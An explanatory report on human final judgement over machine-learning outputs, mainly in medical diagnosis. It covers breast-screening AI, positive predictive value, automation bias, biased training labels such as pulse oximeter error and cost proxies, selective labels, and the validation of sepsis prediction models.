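# Human final judgement over machine-learning outputs in diagnosis and similar decisions: reliance, biased data and responsibility

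## What the model gives, what the person decides, and the terms for both

Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help them make decisions about individual people. Developers fit these models to records of past cases rather than writing the rules by hand. For each new case, a model produces a score, a flag, a marked region on an image or a suggested diagnosis, which this report calls the model output. A reviewer, who may be a doctor, a recruiter, a caseworker or a judge, then accepts, changes or rejects that output and is responsible for the result. The reviewer's decision is called the final judgement.

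Lawmakers and professional bodies favour human oversight of medical AI. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans" and the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires human oversight of diagnostic AI. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of US doctors, also wants physicians to oversee AI systems used in patient care, according to JUCM's 2026 report *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. How much protection human oversight provides depends on what the model shows, how often it is wrong and what the person can check.

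### One mammogram from image to decision

Breast screening is a well-documented case. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and recall the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently and may take a case to a consensus conference. They read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

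Breast radiologists are scarce, and a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tried a different way of assigning them to examinations. Software named Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University reports that the software also marked suspicious findings on the image.

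Suppose a woman's examination scores 8, which counts as intermediate risk. One radiologist opens the images and sees the score and a mark over a small dense area. The radiologist looks closely at the area, judges it harmless, clears the woman and signs. No other doctor looks at the images.

Only one person's name is on the report, but many people shaped it. Radiographers took the older mammograms used to train the model, and radiologists and pathologists recorded which of those women had cancer. ScreenPoint Medical, the developer, built the model and its scale. The screening programme, the deployer, put the software to use and applied the rule that a score of 8 gets a single reader. The reviewer came last and may have had no say in any of this, though many doctors want one. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 55% of respondents wanted their practice to consult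 them about adopting AI tools, and another 30% wanted responsibility for putting the tools in place.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This type of network is suited to images and consists of a long chain of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. The developer trains it on images whose labels record whether cancer was present. For each image, the network computes a score, and the training program adjusts the values slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many rounds, images labelled as cancer tend to get higher scores than the others. The developer then checks the network on labelled images that were not used in training.

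What the network learns to predict is the label, and a label can differ from the truth. Gitau works on software that classifies cells in bone marrow smears. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by the share of plasma cells in the marrow, and experienced specialists can look at the same borderline cell and disagree about whether it is one. If the developer settles the matter by majority vote, the dataset keeps the winning answer and loses the doubt. (Where such errors fall more heavily on some groups of patients than on others, the dataset has label bias.)

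The software raises an alert only when a model's score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. In an example from Gitau, a model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a different, immature blood cell. Software in use often shows only the most likely label, so a doctor who reads "plasma cell" cannot tell this near-tie from a case in which the model gave 99%, even though the label may affect whether a patient starts chemotherapy.

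Showing the percentage helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the event occurs. For example, about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% should turn out to have the condition. Gitau cites research in which modern neural networks tended to be overconfident.

Transpara's 1-to-10 scale is not a probability, and the share of cancers that score a 10 can change with a software update. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of the model on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after an all-clear, the figures hardly differed, at 45.0% and 44.5%. A deployer that installs the update but keeps the same two-reader rule still changes which women get a second reader.

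### What a flag is worth

If a disease has a prevalence of 1%, meaning that 1% of people have it, then in a group of 10,000 people, 100 are sick and 9,900 are healthy. A model with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of the sick people, so it flags 90 and misses 10. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 90% of the healthy people, so it clears 8,910 and wrongly flags 990.

The reviewer sees 1,080 flags, 90 of them true. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is therefore 90 ÷ 1,080, or 8.3%. In general:

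positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here eleven in twelve flags are wrong, although people who hear that a test is "90% accurate" often expect nine in ten to be right. The healthy outnumber the sick 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false alarms. In a specialist clinic where 10% of the patients have the disease, the same model raises 900 true flags and 900 false ones per 10,000 patients, so a flag there has an even chance of being right.

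Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, does not show this. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in the group of 10,000 but would miss every sick person. Gitau makes the same criticism of accuracy as a measure for bone marrow software, because plasma cells may be as few as 1% of the cells in a smear.

Real screening figures are close to the invented ones. MASAI sent roughly 90% of examinations to a single reader, so about 100 in every 1,000 scored a 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 participants, in which radiologists working with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Even if all those cancers were in examinations that scored 10, only about 6 in 100 examinations with that score would have contained a cancer that screening found.

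The radiologists were right to set aside most of the top scores and recall just 2.2% of the women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, puts the positive predictive value of their recalls at 28.3%, against 24.8% under ordinary double reading. It gives 17.9% for AI-supported recalls in a large German study and 33.6% in Denmark. The final analysis of MASAI, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), found specificity of 98.5% both with and without the software and higher sensitivity with it, according to the abstract republished by France's Institut national du cancer. The percentages for AI-supported screening measure the radiologists and the software together, not the model alone.

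### Following the model and overriding it

An override is a final judgement that departs from the model output. It can be right or wrong, and so can going along with the model. The 10,000 people from the example fall into four groups:

| Model output | People | Reviewer follows it | Reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, disease present | 90 | Correct | Under-reliance |
| Flag, no disease | 990 | Over-reliance (commission) | Correct |
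| No flag, disease present | 10 | Over-reliance (omission) | Correct |
| No flag, no disease | 8,910 | Correct | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for instance by sending a healthy woman for a biopsy because the software marked a harmless spot. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. A perfect reviewer would override the model exactly 1,000 times in this example, so the override rate alone can't prove that the model is good or that the doctor is careful.

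Errors of omission are hard to count, because a missed cancer may have been invisible to everyone. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* is a retrospective study of 46 interval cancers. The model had given 19 of them low-risk scores (1 to 7). Radiologists who knew where the cancers had later appeared re-examined the screening images and classed 12 of those 19 as true negatives, with nothing on the image to find. In the other 7, a low score could have led a reader to overlook something visible. The study is small, but it suggests that not every missed cancer should be blamed on a missing flag.

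Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. It is a habit of judgement in the reviewer, and over-reliance is its result in a particular case. Gitau considers it most dangerous when people work under time pressure on demanding tasks with a system they regard as authoritative. A radiologist with hundreds of mammograms to read fits this description. Agreement with a wrong output does not prove bias, since the doctor might have made the same mistake alone, so experimenters compare judgements made with and without the model.

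### Who answers for the result

Suppose the woman whose examination scored 8 had cancer after all. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision and answer for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate her for the harm. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, given what they knew and could control.

The three can fall on different people. The radiologist who signed the reading must explain it, but a court might order the hospital or the developer to pay. Perhaps nobody deserves much blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. Gitau asks whether the fault would lie with a clinician who scrutinised the output too little, a developer who released a foreseeably overconfident model or an institution that installed it without safeguards, and considers the question unresolved in both philosophy and law. Doctors worry about liability too. When the AMA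 asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% ranked them first.

### How many doctors and devices

In an AMA survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, 72% named at least one use of AI. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81% using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. That figure includes a further 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and the AMA's label for the total is "any awareness or use".

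Most of the uses are also only indirectly related to a final judgement on a patient. The most common, at 39%, is summarising research and standards of care. Only 17% of the doctors reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The figures are self-reported, and the AMA cautions that changes to the questionnaire limit comparison between years.

The other common measure is the list of AI-enabled medical devices kept by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, June 2026) cites the agency's figure of about 1,450 authorised devices. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries by September, 1,230 of them in radiology.

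The count can be too low or too high. The FDA warns on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Lee and Youn (2026) point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that a new version of an old product can appear as a separate entry. They counted 331 authorisations in 2025 alone, but add that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted.

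Authorisation also does not show that patients do better. About 96% of the devices in Lee and Youn's data came through a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to a product already on the market. Trials like MASAI are rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers who checked 1,357 cleared devices could link 34 to a registered prospective trial and found 3 that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

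Much software never reaches the FDA's list of authorised devices. The Congressional Research Service explains that US law exempts some decision-support programs from device regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption relies on that review as a safeguard. The list also leaves out any chatbot that a doctor consults about a diagnosis, since the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI by September 2026.

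### The same arrangement outside medicine

A recruiter sees applicants ranked by a model trained on past hiring records. A loan officer sees an estimated risk of default, and a benefits caseworker sees a fraud flag next to a claim. As in the screening clinic, someone recorded the old cases, a developer chose what to predict, a deployer set the threshold, and a reviewer decides and signs. The same arithmetic also applies. If 1% of claims are fraudulent and the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, eleven of every twelve flagged claimants are honest. A caseworker who stops those honest claimants' payments because of the flag commits an error of commission.

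Health insurance decisions concern money but depend on medical need. JUCM reports that the AMA's 2026 policy opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage, and calls for the reviewing physicians to have appropriate expertise.

The fields differ in whether anyone can later check a decision. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious finding on a mammogram is cancer. But a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer never sees the work of a candidate it turned away. The records therefore don't show which refusals were wrong, and developers train the next model on those records.

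## Checking whom the training data cover and what the labels record

Medical records have gaps like those in a lender's files. They cover only the patients who reached a doctor, the tests their doctors ordered and the diagnoses somebody wrote down. A model trained on such records reproduces the gaps but can still score well when tested on the same records. Anyone checking a dataset therefore needs to know which patients are in it, how staff took the measurements and what event the label stands for.

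### Patients missing from the data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all examples. If 95% of the images in a skin dataset show light skin, a change that improves accuracy on dark skin by ten percentage points raises the average by only half a point, so training puts little weight on it. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) adds that models trained mostly on light skin learn the features most relevant to light skin, while a lesion on dark skin may blend into the surrounding pigment.

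SkinGPT-4 combines image analysis with a language model to help diagnose skin disease. Its training images mostly show lighter skin. Researchers at Stanford University and Algoverse tested it on common conditions such as eczema and psoriasis, and dermatologists assessed 300 cases. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports that the model did worse on darker skin.

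Some patients are missing from training data because nobody took an image of them. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of US research, cites several studies in which minority patients were less likely to receive diagnostic imaging. Gaps in training data can make a model much less accurate for underrepresented patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a model for heart scans whose training patients were over 80% white. It misclassified heart failure more than six times as often in Chinese patients as in white patients.

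Skin tone may not be the main reason dermatology models fail on new images. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of tone in a set of images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and attributes most of the drop in performance to differences in which diseases the datasets contain. A dataset could include every skin tone and still lack the diseases common in the clinic that buys the model.

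When a group is missing from the training data, the right remedy is to collect more images of that group, but equal numbers may not be enough. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, King (2025) trained models to tell benign from malignant lesions. Separate models for light, medium and dark skin generally did better than one model trained on a balanced mixture. Merging the light and medium groups could make results worse.

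New images also need correct labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately introduced wrong labels for one group and a shortage of examples into several datasets, and found that the wrong labels made models considerably less fair than the shortage did.

### Instruments that misread some patients

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. During the Covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave oximeters to patients at home. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower.

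Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of the oximeter models from that scheme on 903 patients in intensive care. They compared 11,018 readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood at the same moment, and measured skin tone with an instrument rather than relying on ethnicity. On average, the readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

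A difference of a point or so matters because many patients are close to the threshold. Among darker-skinned patients whose true level was 92% or lower, between 7.6% and 62.2% of readings were above 94%, depending on the device. For lighter-skinned patients the range was 1.2% to 26.9%. This evidence is unusually direct because the readings were compared with arterial blood. However, the patients were on ventilators, so the rates may differ among people at home.

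If a model takes the reading as an input, it underestimates how ill dark-skinned patients are. If the developer uses the reading to define the label "low oxygen", the model learns that low oxygen is rarer in dark-skinned patients. More readings from the same devices would contain the same error.

Better pulse oximeters would help. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, link the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and argue that single-wavelength sources could minimise it. A pilot study of a laser-based prototype, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, reports almost no difference by skin tone. The FDA had not approved the prototype for clinical use, and new devices would not correct the readings already in hospital databases.

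### How uneven recording lowers a prediction

A missed reading and a missed diagnosis have the same effect on a model. Suppose that when a person in group *g* has a condition, the records show it with probability *r*, and that the records never show it for a healthy person. The share of people recorded as ill is then:

recorded risk in group *g* = *r* × true risk in group *g*

The model never sees the true risk. It fits the recorded risk, so even a model that fits perfectly will predict *r* times the truth. Here are two groups that are equally ill but whose illnesses doctors record at different rates:

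| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Recording rate (*r*) | 90% | 60% |
| Model's prediction | 9% | 6% |
| Flagged at a threshold of 8% | Yes | No |
| True risk needed for a flag | 8.9% | 13.3% |

The last row is the threshold divided by the recording rate. People in group B have to be about one and a half times as likely to be ill as people in group A before the software flags them.

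A test on held-out records would not reveal this, because those records contain the same error as the training data. The model predicts 6% for group B, and 6% of group B are recorded as ill, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

With the oximeter that had the most misses, a label of "reading of 94% or lower" would have recorded about 73% of true cases in lighter-skinned patients and 38% in darker-skinned patients. Leaving false alarms aside, if the true risk were 20% in both groups, a model trained on this label would predict 14.6% for lighter-skinned patients and 7.6% for darker-skinned patients.

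### Diagnoses that doctors missed before

The labels in large chest X-ray datasets usually come from software that reads radiologists' old reports. If the radiologist missed a disease, it is missing from the label too. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three such datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images). They counted how often a model output "no finding" for a patient whose label recorded a disease.

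In the dataset with the most information about patients, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy, rather than just less accurate for them. In one dataset, however, men and patients over 80 were the most underdiagnosed.

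Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the labels already contained doctors' underdiagnosis of these groups, but their experiment could not confirm it. When a label wrongly records a sick patient as healthy and the model makes the same error, the test counts its answer as correct. A group with less disease could also have more misses and fewer false alarms at a shared threshold. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) challenged the underdiagnosis finding because of possible bias in the datasets.

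Newer models don't need a disease label for each image, but they can still learn from doctors' judgements. CheXzero, for example, learned from X-rays paired with the text of clinical reports, which record those judgements. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images that had expert labels. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists at finding disease overall, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. In a Spanish dataset, its miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

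Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero's internal features contained information about a patient's race, which the radiologists could barely guess from the same images. This matters because a model can apply a lower recording rate to one group only if it can tell the groups apart. If it can't, its prediction averages across the groups. With two equally large groups in the example above, it would predict 7.5% for everybody, and nobody in either group would reach the 8% threshold.

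Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this by relabelling a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy in datasets of skin, eye and chest images. They trained models on these labels and tested them on the original ones. They also measured how well a model could identify the group from an image, using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

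Where the AUC for distinguishing the groups was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. As the groups became easier to distinguish, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group. Chest X-rays were the worst case, with an AUC of about 0.94 for race and 0.98 for sex. Deleting the race column from a chest X-ray dataset offers little protection, because a model can still infer race from the images.

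### Health costs as a label for health needs

Sometimes the label is accurate but records the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

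The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. This was a reasonable choice, since insurers record costs carefully and care for sick people generally costs more. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

However, Black and white patients with equal costs were not equally healthy. Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

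The bias arises because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. Cost therefore acts like the recording rate in the formula, because the same illness produces lower recorded costs for Black patients. The bias arose even though the software did not use race as an input.

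In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could add patients to the programme themselves, but they corrected only a small part of the difference.

Proxies like this are common outside medicine too. A hiring model may predict supervisors' ratings instead of the quality of someone's work, and a policing model predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers look.

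### Outcomes known only for tested patients

Untested patients have no results, so a model trained on test results learns the risk only among people whom doctors chose to test, even though the deployer may want to use it on everyone. Statisticians call such results selective labels, and they can cause worse problems than lower accuracy.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. The models used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the syndrome by cardiac catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Some forms of the syndrome show clearly on an ECG, but others can occur with a normal one.

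In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with normal ECGs, 50 have a form of the disease that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors catheterise 45 of these 50, because of their chest pain or blood tests, and 95 of the other 950. The disease is therefore present in 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) and 5 of the 860 untested patients (0.6%).

The model's data include the ECGs but not the chest pain, so it learns to assign a 32% risk to a normal ECG. If doctors test everyone with a suspicious ECG and find that 20% are ill, the model will rank patients with normal ECGs as being at higher risk than those with suspicious ones. Its estimates are correct for tested patients but will mislead anyone who applies them to untested patients.

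Schubert and colleagues further trained three large ECG models on emergency patients who had been catheterised. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models' AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, their AUCs for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

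The two outcomes are not the same, and some of the later events were unrelated to a missed coronary syndrome. But the reversal was even clearer with a separate model trained to detect unstable angina, which often does not show on an ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those with the model's lowest scores had a major event, compared with 5.7% of those with its highest.

Treatment decisions can also hide outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Once doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. If a model learns from those deaths that such patients don't recover, its predictions may encourage doctors to withdraw life support from similar patients.

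### Marks left by hospitals and scanners

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the condition. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists examples from earlier research, including surgeons' pen marks on skin, left and right markers on X-rays, and the make of an MRI scanner. Chest drains are another shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that recognises drains can appear to detect collapsed lungs while missing the patients who still need treatment.

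A model can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting disease. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and pneumonia is present in 30% of the images from the first and 2% of those from the second. A model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled data, but 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than chance.

*Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes an early case in which researchers trained models to detect pneumonia using X-rays from three hospital systems. The models did far better on new images from the hospital systems they had been trained on than on images from elsewhere.

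Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model already trained by someone else on a broad collection of images. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites tests of ten foundation models for pathology slides, all of which also strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. Their errors tended to follow similarities between slides from the same centre.

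A model that contains information about which hospital an image came from does not necessarily use it to diagnose. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site of a brain scan could be read from a network's features even before the network was trained, so part of the signal is in the images themselves. A stronger check is to scan the same tissue on two machines and see whether the model's output changes.

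Developers can also try to remove the signal that identifies the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang on a pathology model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. However, hospitals differ in how sick their patients are as well as in their equipment, so removing every trace of the hospital may also remove useful medical information.

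### Why more records don't help, and what does

In the example with two groups, going from ten thousand records to ten million would make the estimate for group B more precise, but it would still be about 6%. The true figure of 10% can't be learned from the records, because they would look the same if group B were underdiagnosed, with a true risk of 10% and a recording rate of 60%, or if it were healthier, with a true risk of about 6.7% and a recording rate of 90%.

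Jones and Glocker argue that opposite explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, so every method of correcting bias depends on an assumption from outside the dataset. Sometimes one outside number is enough to make the correction. If a survey that tests everyone finds the condition in 10% of group B, the recording rate must be 60%, and dividing the predicted 6% by 0.6 gives the correct 10%. This works only if doctors miss cases at the same rate throughout the group.

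*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) applied a more elaborate version of this idea to cancer. It combined a known overall prevalence with limits on how far doctors' testing decisions could depart from patients' risk. The resulting risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses, and the inferred testing pattern matched known public health policies.

**Choosing a different label** has the best record in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted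 for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model's group.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%. But the count includes only diagnosed conditions, so if doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, some of the bias remains.

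For the ECG models, Schubert and colleagues replaced the broad label of acute coronary syndrome with narrower types of heart attack. Among untested patients, models trained on the narrower labels had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for major cardiac events, compared with 0.52 for the broad label. Among patients tested by catheterisation, the broad label did better, at 0.69 compared with about 0.63, so a developer who looked only at tested patients would have picked the label that did worse among untested ones.

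Arterial blood tests provided an independent check on the oximeters' readings, and biopsies provide one for diagnoses of skin lesions. Repeating such tests for every patient in a database is expensive, so Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues tried to get the same information from test records that hospitals and GP surgeries already hold (*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, 2026).

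They studied chronic kidney disease in British patients. The odds of having a urine test for it in any six months are about ten times as high for people with diabetes, so a patient without diabetes may have the disease for years before anyone notices. The method treats the true stage of disease as hidden and each test result, positive or negative, as partial evidence of it. If one group's cases tend to be advanced when doctors find them, the method infers that earlier cases went unnoticed. It then estimates who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as they test people with diabetes, and trains a new model on those estimates.

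In simulations, where the true number of cases was known, the undertested group had 1.34 times as many cases as the ordinary model predicted. The correction brought this ratio down to 1.02. For the kidney patients without diabetes, it lowered the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. The kidney result is weaker evidence, because nobody can observe how many diagnoses equal testing would have produced, so the comparison relies on the method's own estimate. The method also assumes that the tests are always right and that the disease never improves.

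For cardiac arrest, no later test can show what would have happened without the treatment decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* uses experts' judgements of this instead, but they may reflect the same pessimism that led to the decision.

When patients are chosen for testing at random, symptoms that the model can't see no longer determine whose results enter the data. Schubert and colleagues compared testing policies in a simulation in which 70% of cases were invisible to the model. With random testing, the model ranked untested patients better than chance. The ranking got worse as the choice of patients depended more on symptoms, and under fully targeted testing the AUC was 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

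They also tried keeping the targeted tests and giving more weight to patients who resembled the untested ones. This failed when the weights were based only on the model's inputs, but worked when they also included the hidden symptoms, which a real developer may not know.

Doctors can't catheterise people at random, because the procedure is invasive, but they can follow untested patients and record who later has a heart attack or dies. Schubert and colleagues discovered the reversal this way. Random checks are easier where the test is cheap and safe, such as a second blood sample or a repeat reading of an old scan. A lender can do something similar by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some won't repay, but the lender will learn how many do.

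## Testing the model for each patient group, before use and during it

A hospital that buys a finished model has to test how well it works on its own patients. Hospitals usually start by running the model on local cases without showing doctors its outputs, then compare its results between patient groups and set a threshold. They then put the model to use and keep taking the same measurements. These become harder to interpret once the model is live, because doctors act on its outputs and so change the outcomes.

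### Running the model where nobody can see it

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software scores patients as they arrive but hides the scores from the staff treating them. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers checked its accuracy month by month.

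A silent trial can also help a hospital configure the software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the results of a silent trial of a chest X-ray tool were used to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

The main limitation of silent trials is that nobody responds to the model's outputs. *AI as an intervention* recommends them for measuring how a model behaves in new conditions, but treats randomised trials as the way to find out whether patients benefit. The way silent trials are run also varies a lot. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on models in use, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for them. A vendor's statement that a model has passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of the trial.

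For each group of patients, the hospital needs the model's sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration. The AUC is not enough, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If a model halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but fewer patients would reach the threshold.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before there was much independent evidence of how well it worked.

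*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) mistakenly described the AUC as the share of patients the model classified correctly. The model also raised alerts on nearly a fifth of hospitalised patients.

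Epic objected to the choice of threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. It would, but the model would also miss more cases, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUC.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition, based on billing codes alone, imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

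Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. They chose the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
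|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with its own threshold, Michigan would have flagged about 50 patients a day, of whom about 7 had sepsis or would develop it.

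The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before a usable score existed. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

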